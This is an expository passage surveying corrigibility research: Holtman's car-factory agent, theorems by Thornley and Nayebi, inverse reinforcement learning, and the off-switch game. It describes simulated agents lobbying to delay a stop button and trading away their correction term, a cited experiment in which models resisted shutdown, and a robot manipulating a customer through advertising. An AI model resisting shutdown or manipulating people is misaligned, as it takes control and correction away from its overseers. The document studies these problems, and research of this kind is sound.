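This proof depends heavily on the features of the class. An agent for which shutdown is always worth 0 and continuing is worth 10 is far outside the window in the example above. The agent also takes the shutdown action itself, and the model has no separate button for a person to press.

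### Holtman's car factory

Holtman designed a reward function with correction terms and tested it in a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby people to press a "stop petrol cars" button earlier or later. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car built before the press, −2 for each one built afterwards, and 1 for each electric car at any time. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after 6 of the 25 steps.

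With no correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever lobbying had any effect. If one lobbying action could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, the simulated people never pressed the button. Holtman also tried different rewards for electric cars after the press. At a lobbying power of 0.6 steps, a reward of 2 stopped the lobbying. The agent lobbied for a later press at a reward of 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5, so again only a narrow range of values worked.

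When the button is pressed, Holtman's correction gives the agent a one-off reward of V_N − V_S, calculated at that moment, where V_N is what the agent could have expected from then on with its normal reward function and V_S is what it can expect with its shutdown reward function. The agent then earns V_S by behaving as it should after a press, so its total is V_N, the same as if nobody had pressed the button. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power shown, from 0.2 to 5.

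In the earlier example, this sets s equal to v, at the top of the window, whatever v is. Any penalty for touching the button is then enough to deter the agent. In the simulation, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced that step's production by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and pressed or disabled the button if production rose by 1%. Holtman therefore relies partly on engineering for the second and third criteria. For example, the agent might need regular permission messages signed with a secret key that would take a lot of resources to steal.

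### Preserving the shutdown behaviour

Holtman attributes part of the earlier failure on the fourth criterion to modelling the utility function as outside the world, where nothing can change it. He puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent could lose it. The agent evaluates its future using its current function, and Holtman proves that this gives it an incentive to protect that function, including the part that deals with shutdown.

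This still doesn't give the agent a reason to preserve the machinery it will need after the stop button is pressed, or to avoid building a second assembly line that ignores stop signals. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the shutdown reward function could no longer achieve a minimum score. In the simulation, the agent then chose a second line that it could stop. But the penalty doesn't cover a sub-agent that only makes petrol engines, because the reward function counts only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to usually want to be able to stop such sub-agents anyway, but doesn't prove it.

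He does prove that the agent acts exactly like a normal agent (with the added penalty) before the button press, and exactly like a shutdown agent afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent's chosen actions always preserve its reward function, and that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function the agent contains.

These assumptions can fail. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent new petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. A penalty for changing the reward function raises the number of cars needed to about 5,000. Holtman concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible universe.

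Corrigibility also makes the agent somewhat less efficient. The agent invests as if nobody will ever press the button, even when it knows exactly when someone will. In one run, it spent the last step before the press improving its petrol assembly line and never used the improvement.

### Which assumption does Holtman's agent break?

Holtman's agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward, but Nayebi's proposition does not cover it because shutdown is not always worth zero. Unlike Nayebi's agent, which counts tampered rewards as real, Holtman's evaluates the future with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by increasing later rewards unless doing so also produces more cars. The proposition therefore does not rule out scalar rewards in general.

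The answer is less clear for Thornley's theorems. He points out that agents with Armstrong's correction terms violate menu-independence, and something similar seems true of agents with Holtman's terms. The value of shutdown depends on what the agent could otherwise have done, so the same history of car production can be worth more in a world where the factory had better prospects.

In a single world with fixed physics, however, Holtman's reward function gives each history a definite value, and the agent can meet all six conditions of the First Theorem. It leaves the button alone because it is indifferent between a press and no press, and the theorem applies only to agents that prefer one to the other. The agent still has preferences between many short and long trajectories, as the Second Theorem requires, but its choices about the button are never between two trajectories that it ranks differently.

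If utility at each step means the value of the cars produced, the unused assembly line example violates Pareto indifference, one of the conditions of the Third Theorem. Two histories can have the same production and the same shutdown time while only one includes the improved line. The agent prefers that history because its correction term is larger.

### Do the theorems show that shutdown will be hard when it matters?

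Thorstad accepts Thornley's theorem but questions how much it supports arguments for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly drastic and permanent loss). Those arguments depend on the more specific claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to such a catastrophe.

His main objection relies on the difference between conditional and unconditional preferences. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, but prefer dropping it once its owner has asked. Thornley's theorem describes how an agent acts given its preference between shutting down and continuing, but in the theorem's setting nobody has yet asked it to shut down.

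A shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if there is a catastrophe, and shutdown is worth 0. If the agent thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected value of continuing is about 9. If an urgent request raises that probability to 5%, the expected value falls to −40.5 and the agent prefers shutdown. "The Off-Switch Game" studies this kind of deference, which comes from the agent's uncertainty.

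A request can also matter in itself. An agent that cares about people's preferences will not be indifferent between obeying a request and resisting it, so it violates Thornley's third condition. Thornley would reply that an aversion to resisting requests is hard to train reliably. Thorstad answers that designers need to train it specially only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He thinks this assumption needs its own defence, because an agent can fail to do some of what people want without being that indifferent to them.

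This is a fair objection to using the theorem alone as evidence of catastrophic risk, but it is less reassuring if the agent's utility function omits or misjudges the harm people are worried about. In the example, if the function also scored the catastrophe at 10, the request would not change the value of continuing.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár (2023). They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the situations the agent encountered, and they prove that most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad objects that this assumption means training teaches the agent nothing about situations it hasn't seen, and compares it with expecting a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes to be open to stealing an albino one.

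Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence limited. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad notes that the original study had a single task with no serious harm at stake. All three of the resistant models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about whether newer models resist shutdown.

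### Incomplete preferences

Thornley, in an online post also called *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes dropping the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete. The agent would have no preference between any two trajectories in which shutdown happens at different times. It could still prefer one trajectory to another when shutdown happens at the same time in both, so it could do useful work.

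This requires a gap in the agent's preferences rather than indifference, because indifference ends when either option improves slightly. If you are indifferent between two envelopes that each contain $3, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But you might have no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, and still have none if one of the salaries rose by a dollar. Similarly, the agent can prefer earning $2 to $1 in a long trajectory and have no preference between either of these and a particular short trajectory, which would be impossible if it had a complete ranking of trajectories.

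In the example at the start of this section, disabling the button makes a long trajectory certain but lowers its value from 10 to 9.9. The agent has no preference about the change in length, so it can base its choice on the loss of 0.1. Preferences over individual trajectories do not determine how the agent should compare gambles like these, so Thornley adds a rule, Timestep Dominance, that has the agent compare its options separately for each possible time of shutdown. The designers must also ensure that manipulating the button always involves some loss for the agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game.

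To train such agents, Thornley suggests reducing their reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length. This encourages them to choose between lengths at random, which he takes as a sign that they have no preference. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to extend the game. The agents learned to vary the game's length almost as randomly as possible and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had.

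Thorstad objects that this makes agents worse at their task when extending a trajectory would help. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 99. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 99, while one that chooses each length half the time averages 50. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents a perfect score, because it compares the coins collected in each game with the most available at that length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

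### Ranked objectives

Nayebi proposes keeping a numerical objective but rewarding safe behaviour directly. In his one-round game, an assistant can disable the off switch and act, shut itself down, or wait for a human to approve or reject its action. Its objective has five parts, in descending order of weight:

- Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down.
- Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the switch works.
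- Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise.
- Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
- The task: a utility between −B and B.

Suppose B is 1, the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, and the weights are 12, 7, 6, 5 and 1. If the assistant waits, its lowest possible total is 12 − 6 − 5 − 1 = 0. If it doesn't wait, its highest possible total is −12 + 6 + 1 = −5. It therefore waits, whatever it believes about the task. Nayebi proves that with large enough gaps between the weights, the assistant also tells the truth and minimises its impact, and then does the task as well as it can within those limits.

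Nayebi's objective is a single weighted sum, although he describes it as a ranking. It avoids his impossibility result because it rewards the assistant for waiting and the game has no tampering action with a larger reward.

A perfectly corrigible assistant can still do harm, for example if acting is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything. Nayebi can guarantee non-negative expected task utility only if the human rejects actions that look worse than shutdown and shutdown itself has non-negative expected value.

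### Error bounds and undecidability

A real assistant would have to learn this objective and might not maximise it perfectly. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in one round is at most C × (planning error + 4 × model error), where failure means not waiting, lying or having an avoidable impact. C is the sum of the reciprocals of the safety margins. For the weights above, the margins are 5, 5 and 0.5, so C = 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 2.4. If both errors are 0.002, the probability of failure is at most 2.4%.

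The model error here is the largest error in the total objective over all possible histories. Mean-squared error, mentioned in the abstract, would be easier to measure but would not be enough for this proof, because a learned function can be accurate almost everywhere and still be badly wrong in a few states. Cross and colleagues showed this with their spiked functions.

The bound for several rounds is much harder to satisfy. Every safety margin must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by B), where γ is the discount factor. The required order of the weights keeps the smallest margin below a fifth of that sum, so the condition can hold only if γ is less than 1/11. The theorem therefore covers only agents that value a reward one round later at less than 1/11 of its immediate value. Holtman's simulations used a discount factor of 0.9.

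The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 1/12, it includes a factor of 1 + 12 + 144 = 157 for three rounds, and each further round multiplies the factor by about 12. Patient agents might still be safe with these objectives, but the theorem does not prove it.

Attackers might also replace the assistant's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can solve this problem in general. For any program, we can build an agent that runs it and violates corrigibility if and only if the program stops. A program that could detect every violation would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

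This does not prevent people from proving a particular agent safe. Nayebi also shows that, under certain conditions, a checker can efficiently test an agent over a limited number of steps. But a test of the first 1,000 steps cannot rule out misbehavior at step 1,001.

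## Inferring what people want from what they do

The agents in the previous section all have objectives that a designer wrote. A robot could instead learn its objective by watching people, but then it has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to separate the two.

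### Three explanations for a cup of coffee

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, both unknown. The reward function scores each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation, so the planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into the policy she follows.

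Suppose a customer orders coffee when she could have had tea. At least three pairs are compatible with this choice.

| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Planner | What a helpful robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational coffee-lover | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward | coffee |
| Anti-rational coffee-hater | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward | tea |
| Indifferent person with a habit | 0 | 0 | picks coffee whatever the rewards are | either |

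Watching her order again doesn't help. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to her loving and hating coffee, and 90% probability to her planner picking the highest reward rather than the lowest. After she orders one coffee, the probability that she loves it is 90%. After a thousand it is still 90%, because a coffee lover whose planner picks the highest reward and a coffee hater whose planner picks the lowest would both have ordered every one. The 90% comes entirely from the robot's initial assumption about her planner.

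### The no-free-lunch theorem

The first theorem generalises the example. *For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy.* To prove it, Armstrong and Mindermann choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce it.

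The theorem assumes that the robot knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

To find out how much this ignorance could cost, they borrow a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. It is about robots whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. *If every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.*

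For example, suppose the robot has ten steps and can spend each one in the shower, where its sensor reads 1, or baking cakes, where it reads 0. In one possible world the sensor is right, and in another the true rewards are reversed, so cakes are worth 1 and the shower is worth 0. A robot that spends k steps in the shower earns k in the first world and 10 − k in the second. The best policy earns 10 in either, so the robot's regret is 10 − k in the first world and k in the second. The larger of these is at least 5, compared with 10 for the worst policy.

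The general proof works the same way. For every possible world, Everitt and colleagues construct a second one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the robot observes the same thing in both. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's imperfect behaviour replaces the faulty sensor. They describe the possible regret as near-maximal in their introduction, but their theorem only guarantees half of the maximum. The robot in the example can keep its regret to that half by dividing its time equally between the shower and the cakes.

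### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

We can usually get around no-free-lunch theorems by assuming that simpler explanations are more likely. If a coin has landed heads 1,000 times, "it always lands heads" is a better guess than "it lands heads 1,000 times and then tails", even though both fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this assumption doesn't reliably work for inferring preferences.

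They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They then point out three *degenerate* pairs that fit any policy:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner always returns the person's actual policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
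- The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the lowest.

None of these is a good guide to helping anyone. Suppose the customer orders coffee at 9 p.m., lies awake and regrets it. If her reward is 1 for whatever she does, then both the late coffee and lying awake were exactly what she wanted. A robot that maximised this reward would keep serving her coffee at night.

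All three pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Adding two instructions to the shortest program for any compatible pair, including the true one, gives a program for a degenerate pair. The first instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which produces the policy, and the second turns the policy into the degenerate pair. If these instructions take 50 bits, the shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most 50 bits longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair. We can also reverse the sign of the true reward function and have the planner reverse it back, which fits the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the program.

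However, despite the near-tie in length, a standard simplicity prior could still pick out the true pair if it happened to be the simplest. The prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a pair that is 50 bits longer is about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the further claim that any pair we would consider reasonable is well above the minimum length. They state this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it.

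One argument is that human biases involve a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of this effect, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A program that specifies one particular division into preferences and mistakes would therefore need information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to make the division.

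These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but a complicated pair can still be the shortest explanation of complicated behaviour. It can also contain more information than the behaviour without being longer. We cannot tell from the first million digits of π which formula produced them, yet a program that uses such a formula is far shorter than one that lists the digits. If the brain computed actions from a separate store of preferences, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might do so too. But it seems at least as likely that the brain has no such clean division. In that case, the shortest program for the behaviour would not contain one either, and adding a degenerate division would lengthen the program less than adding the right one.

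The result also depends on the programming language, as did the simplicity of the spiked utility functions. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude languages contrived to make the true pair short by requiring that the language can express the extra instructions briefly. But they count as "brief" any length below what we find intuitively low. Nobody could design such a language without first knowing the true pair.

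Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. A measure that also penalises slow programs still favours the pair with zero reward, since running it takes about as long as running the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as a pair that treats the customer as indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the other half.

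This matters when a robot has to decide what to bring the customer, but not when it only has to predict what she will order, because every compatible pair makes the same predictions.

### What more observation can settle

If the robot knows the planner, watching someone in new environments can be very informative. Suppose a customer at home can walk to a café, where she can have coffee or tea. She is known to be rational and to value a reward one step later at 0.9 of its immediate value. Two reward functions fit her behaviour:

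| Action | She likes coffee | She likes the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the café | −1 | 8 |
| Drink coffee there | 10 | 0 |
| Drink tea there | 4 | −6 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Whether she likes the coffee or the walk, a trip for coffee is worth 8, a trip for tea is worth 2.6 and staying at home is worth 0, so she behaves the same on ordinary days. Observing her on one day when she knows the café is closed is enough to tell which she likes, because she stays at home if she likes the coffee and goes out anyway if she likes the walk.

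The same observation fits both a rational coffee-lover and someone who picks the worst option and whose rewards are those in the first column with all the signs reversed. On the closed day, this second person would get +1 for walking and 0 for staying at home, so she also stays at home. Reversing both the rewards and the planner cancels out in the same way in any other environment.

The difference between the two columns follows a general pattern. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a theorem for people who are noisily rational, choosing better actions more often but not always. If the robot knows the environment and the discount factor, their behaviour determines the reward function up to a *potential*. A potential assigns each state a number, which the person gains on arriving (discounted by one step) and loses on leaving. The café's potential here is 10, so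 the reward for the walk rises by 9 and the reward for each drink falls by 10. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward function learned from sufficiently different environments can work in a new one, even if the robot cannot determine the function completely.

When several reward functions fit the same behaviour, researchers call the reward *partially identifiable*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains under the standard models of human behaviour. This ambiguity matters little if a robot only has to imitate someone, but a lot if it has to find out what that person wants.

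For noisily rational people, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that all reward functions consistent with such a person's policy rank all policies in the same order. Perfectly rational people reveal less. If someone always orders coffee, the robot can't tell whether to bring tea or cocoa when the coffee runs out, but it could if they occasionally ordered tea and hardly ever ordered cocoa.

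An observer may also not know what the agent believes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and she is rational in both cases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the wider problem of inferring an agent's model of the world as well as its rewards.

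### Small errors in the model of the person

A robot never knows anyone's planner exactly. Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, which is roughly right. Skalse and Abate asked whether a roughly right planner leads to a roughly right reward function, and found that often there is no guarantee that it does. They measured the error in the reward function on a scale from 0, which means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, the largest possible error.

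One harmless mistake is misjudging how noisy someone's choices are. If the robot thinks the customer's choices are twice as noisy as they are, it infers differences in reward twice as large as the true ones, but it still ranks the rewards in the same order.

By contrast, if the robot's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the model cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. Suppose the coffee-lover in the café example discounts at 0.9, but the robot assumes 0.89. Her behaviour is then consistent with a reward of 889.1 for the walk, −990 for coffee and −996 for tea. At 0.89, a trip for coffee is worth 889.1 − 881.1 = 8, as it should be. At her real discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 889.1 − 891 = −1.9, so a robot that plans for her with this reward function and the correct discount factor keeps her at home.

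The same is true of errors about how the world works. A reward of 900 for a spilled cup and −100 for an intact one averages 0 if 10% of cups spill, so the robot cannot rule out this reward by watching her order drinks. If 11% spill, it averages 10, which makes ordering drinks look attractive.

Errors in recording behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Under a common version of the noisy model, a customer who values coffee 0.02 more than tea orders it 50.5% of the time, and one who values it 0.02 less orders it 49.5% of the time. A robot that miscounts by one percentage point may therefore get a customer's preference backwards. This does no harm if she barely cares which drink she gets, but it does if she cares a lot and her choices are close to even because she is distracted when she orders.

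These results show only that bad cases exist. A robot that ruled out rewards as extreme as 889.1 and −990 would avoid the problem in the café example. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction, but warn that it must not exclude the true reward function. They also note that their measure of error is strict. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

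*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard noisy model can explain any policy that takes every action at least occasionally. Fitting the model to such a policy always produces some reward function, but not necessarily the person's own, so a good fit to the data is no evidence that the model is right.

### Checking one source against another

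Everitt and colleagues tried to limit the damage from a faulty reward signal, and found that a robot can do badly even when it knows the signal may be wrong. Their robot tries to maximise the true reward and treats its sensor readings only as evidence. Its environment is easy to move around in and has plenty of good states, and at most two readings are corrupt. With ten states where corruption is possible, the robot can still lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum reward of 1. This is because it settles on the state that looks best, and in one of the worlds that fit its observations, that state is the worst.

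Nothing ever contradicts the faulty reading because the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which gives the robot information about states other than the one it is in. Stories and people's careful evaluations of a situation provide this kind of feedback. CIRL does too, because a person who chooses one action over another reveals something about the states each would lead to.

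They proved that the robot can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from somewhere it knows to be safe or from more than 2q places, of which at most q give corrupt readings. If at most two places are corrupt, five readings of the shower's reward are enough, because at least three are right and the right ones all agree. If the robot learns this way, its average regret per step falls towards zero.

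The proof requires errors to depend on where the robot is, as they do with a wet sensor. But an irrational person has the same biases wherever she is observed. If the customer underestimates how badly late coffee affects her sleep, five observations of her in five cafés all contain the same mistake, and a majority vote selects it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human irrationality probably needs different assumptions, and that without any assumptions the robot cannot distinguish a world with no errors from one where all the errors are consistent, as they are with the anti-rational coffee-hater.

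A second source of evidence about what people want helps more if its biases differ from those of the first. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the customer orders coffee at 9 p.m. but in the morning disapproves of ordering it that late, the difference may be due to bias. The robot still has to assume that her judgment in the morning is closer to what she wants.

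### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, since they are about which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People make them all the time. Most of us would agree that the customer made a mistake by ordering coffee at night, and we could not have learned this from the customer's behaviour alone.

The assumptions can be fairly weak. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from people who are still learning how to act well. It still makes assumptions about the planner, but they are weaker than assuming that people are noisily rational or greedy learners.

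It is an open question how many assumptions a robot would need. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough, such as "this is a case of anchoring, and anchoring is a bias". Once the robot has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases overlap too much for this to work. He argues that the anchoring bias is formally very similar to a preference for a taste, and quite unlike other biases such as hindsight bias. The robot might then classify the labelled examples correctly but misclassify other cases. Without the right initial assumptions, it could read every psychology paper and learn only what people write, not how to tell their preferences from their biases.

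Armstrong wrote before large language models came into wide use, and these models can now produce fluent text about human biases. That ability makes the optimistic scenario more plausible, but it doesn't show that a model's concept of a preference would stay accurate in cases where people have given no guidance.

Looking inside the person's head might also help. If we could see that Alice calculates her chances from the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, and that raises the same kind of question.

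A robot that misjudges what people want can mistake manipulation for help. Suppose it can either leave a customer alone, which is worth 10 to her, or use advertising to make her crave sweets. If she then buys sweets every day, she may have come to like them, or the robot may have overridden her judgement. Her behaviour fits both explanations. If the robot gives the first explanation a probability of 1%, with an outcome worth 100 to her, and the second 99%, with an outcome worth 9.5, then manipulating her has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4. This is more than the 10 from leaving her alone, so the robot manipulates her.

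### What CIRL adds and assumes

CIRL gives the human a reason to teach. In the office example, the robot understood her because it knew how she would have acted for any other value of θ. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it knew her planner. CIRL doesn't contradict their theorem that observation cannot provide this information, because it assumes the robot already has it. If the information is wrong, the robot may misread her orders, whether she asks for coffee or tells it to shut down.

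CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* gives an example in which an AI asks someone what he really wants. He says money, and confirms it when the AI asks whether he is sure. An AI that assumes he knows his own reward function has no reason to ask further and starts maximising his money. If it assumed he had only a rough idea of what he wants, it would ask whether he would still want the money if he could buy nothing with it and everyone despised him.

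### Teaching a robot in one move

In 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* showed exactly how much a human can gain by teaching a robot. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human knows which shape she wants, and the robot initially thinks there is a 20% chance it is A.

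Suppose the robot treats her as a perfectly rational builder who ignores it. It then expects someone building A to put her block at the side, and someone building B to choose the side or the top with equal probability. If she puts her block at the side, the probability of A rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot completes B by putting the last one at the side, so she can't get shape A with either move.

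In general, if the robot initially assigns probability b to A, a block at the side can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026) describes such a ceiling as a hard bound that holds no matter how rational the human is. The ceiling comes from treating the robot as a passive observer.

The human can pass the ceiling if she takes the robot's reasoning into account and the robot expects her to:

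1. She considers how a passive observer would respond to each move, allowing for some randomness in its choice.
2. If she wants B, she puts her block on top, because this leaves the observer in no doubt. If she wants A, she puts it at the side, because no other move could work.
3. A robot that expects this reasoning takes a block at the side as conclusive evidence for A, and places the last block at the side too.

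This is called *pragmatic-pedagogic* reasoning, because the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't lower the human's reward. The second condition holds in the block game, where the top and the side are equally good first moves for B, but not in the office example, where teaching lowers the human's reward in the first round.

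The result does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes the planner is known. It also assumes that the robot has a finite list of goals that includes the right one, and that both players know the starting probabilities. The robot is guaranteed to become certain of the goal only in the limit where the human is perfectly rational, which means the planner's rationality parameter goes to infinity. If the parameter is 5 and the imagined observer's is 1, a block at the side raises the probability of A from 20% to about 71%. If both are 1, the probability rises to only 31%, and the robot still builds B.

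The robot can also do worse than a passive observer if the human doesn't teach. Suppose that 80% of people want B, and that half of those who want B start at the side, as they would if they were building alone. The pragmatic robot builds A for that half, so it fails 40% of all people. The passive observer always builds B and fails only the 20% who want A. If someone who wants A has an anti-rational planner, she puts her block on top, and the robot builds B with complete confidence.

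*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* answers the worry about wrong models by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the example, anyone who learns that the side means A and the top means B can get either shape, while the passive observer builds B whatever the person does. This is an advantage, and the robot no longer has to guess how people act when they haven't been told the code. It must still assume that people who know the code will signal the shape they want.

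## The off-switch game: when a CIRL robot defers

Pressing an off switch can signal what a person wants, so a CIRL robot can treat a press as evidence that its plan is bad for that person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when this gives the robot a reason not to disable the switch.

### Acting, asking or switching off

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. As in any CIRL game, both players receive the same payoff.

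| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait (defer) | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot assistant can book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first and Alice is rational, she approves with 60% probability, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

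### The theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. *If the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of the larger of U and 0. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, deferring is strictly better than both.*

A rational human lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. The average payoff from deferring is therefore at least E[U], the average from acting directly, and at least 0, the payoff from switching off. Deferring beats acting by the average loss it avoids and beats switching off by the average gain it keeps. Both differences are positive if U can be either positive or negative.

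In the hotel example, the avoided loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8, the difference between 18 and 10. The next table shows how this advantage depends on the robot's beliefs.

| Robot's belief about U (all values equally likely) | Acting | Deferring | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −90 to 110 | 10 | 30.25 | 20.25 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

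Deferring becomes more attractive when the robot is more uncertain about an action's value but its average estimate stays the same, and less attractive when the robot is more confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern for normally distributed beliefs.

The theorem requires the human's decision to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time regardless of the hotel's value, waiting would have an expected utility of only 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 10 for booking at once, so the robot would book without waiting.

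The robot's deference also relies on uncertainty. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking a perfectly rational human, and it loses by asking one who might be wrong. This is why a robot that has learned all it can may stop deferring, a problem known as fully updated deference. But even a robot that knew Alice's values exactly could need an off switch, because she might know something about the world that it doesn't, such as that the hotel has just flooded.

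In a simulation with randomly drawn customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. An assistant that disregards what it knows about Alice will ask for her approval but will often propose the wrong hotel.

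### A human who makes mistakes

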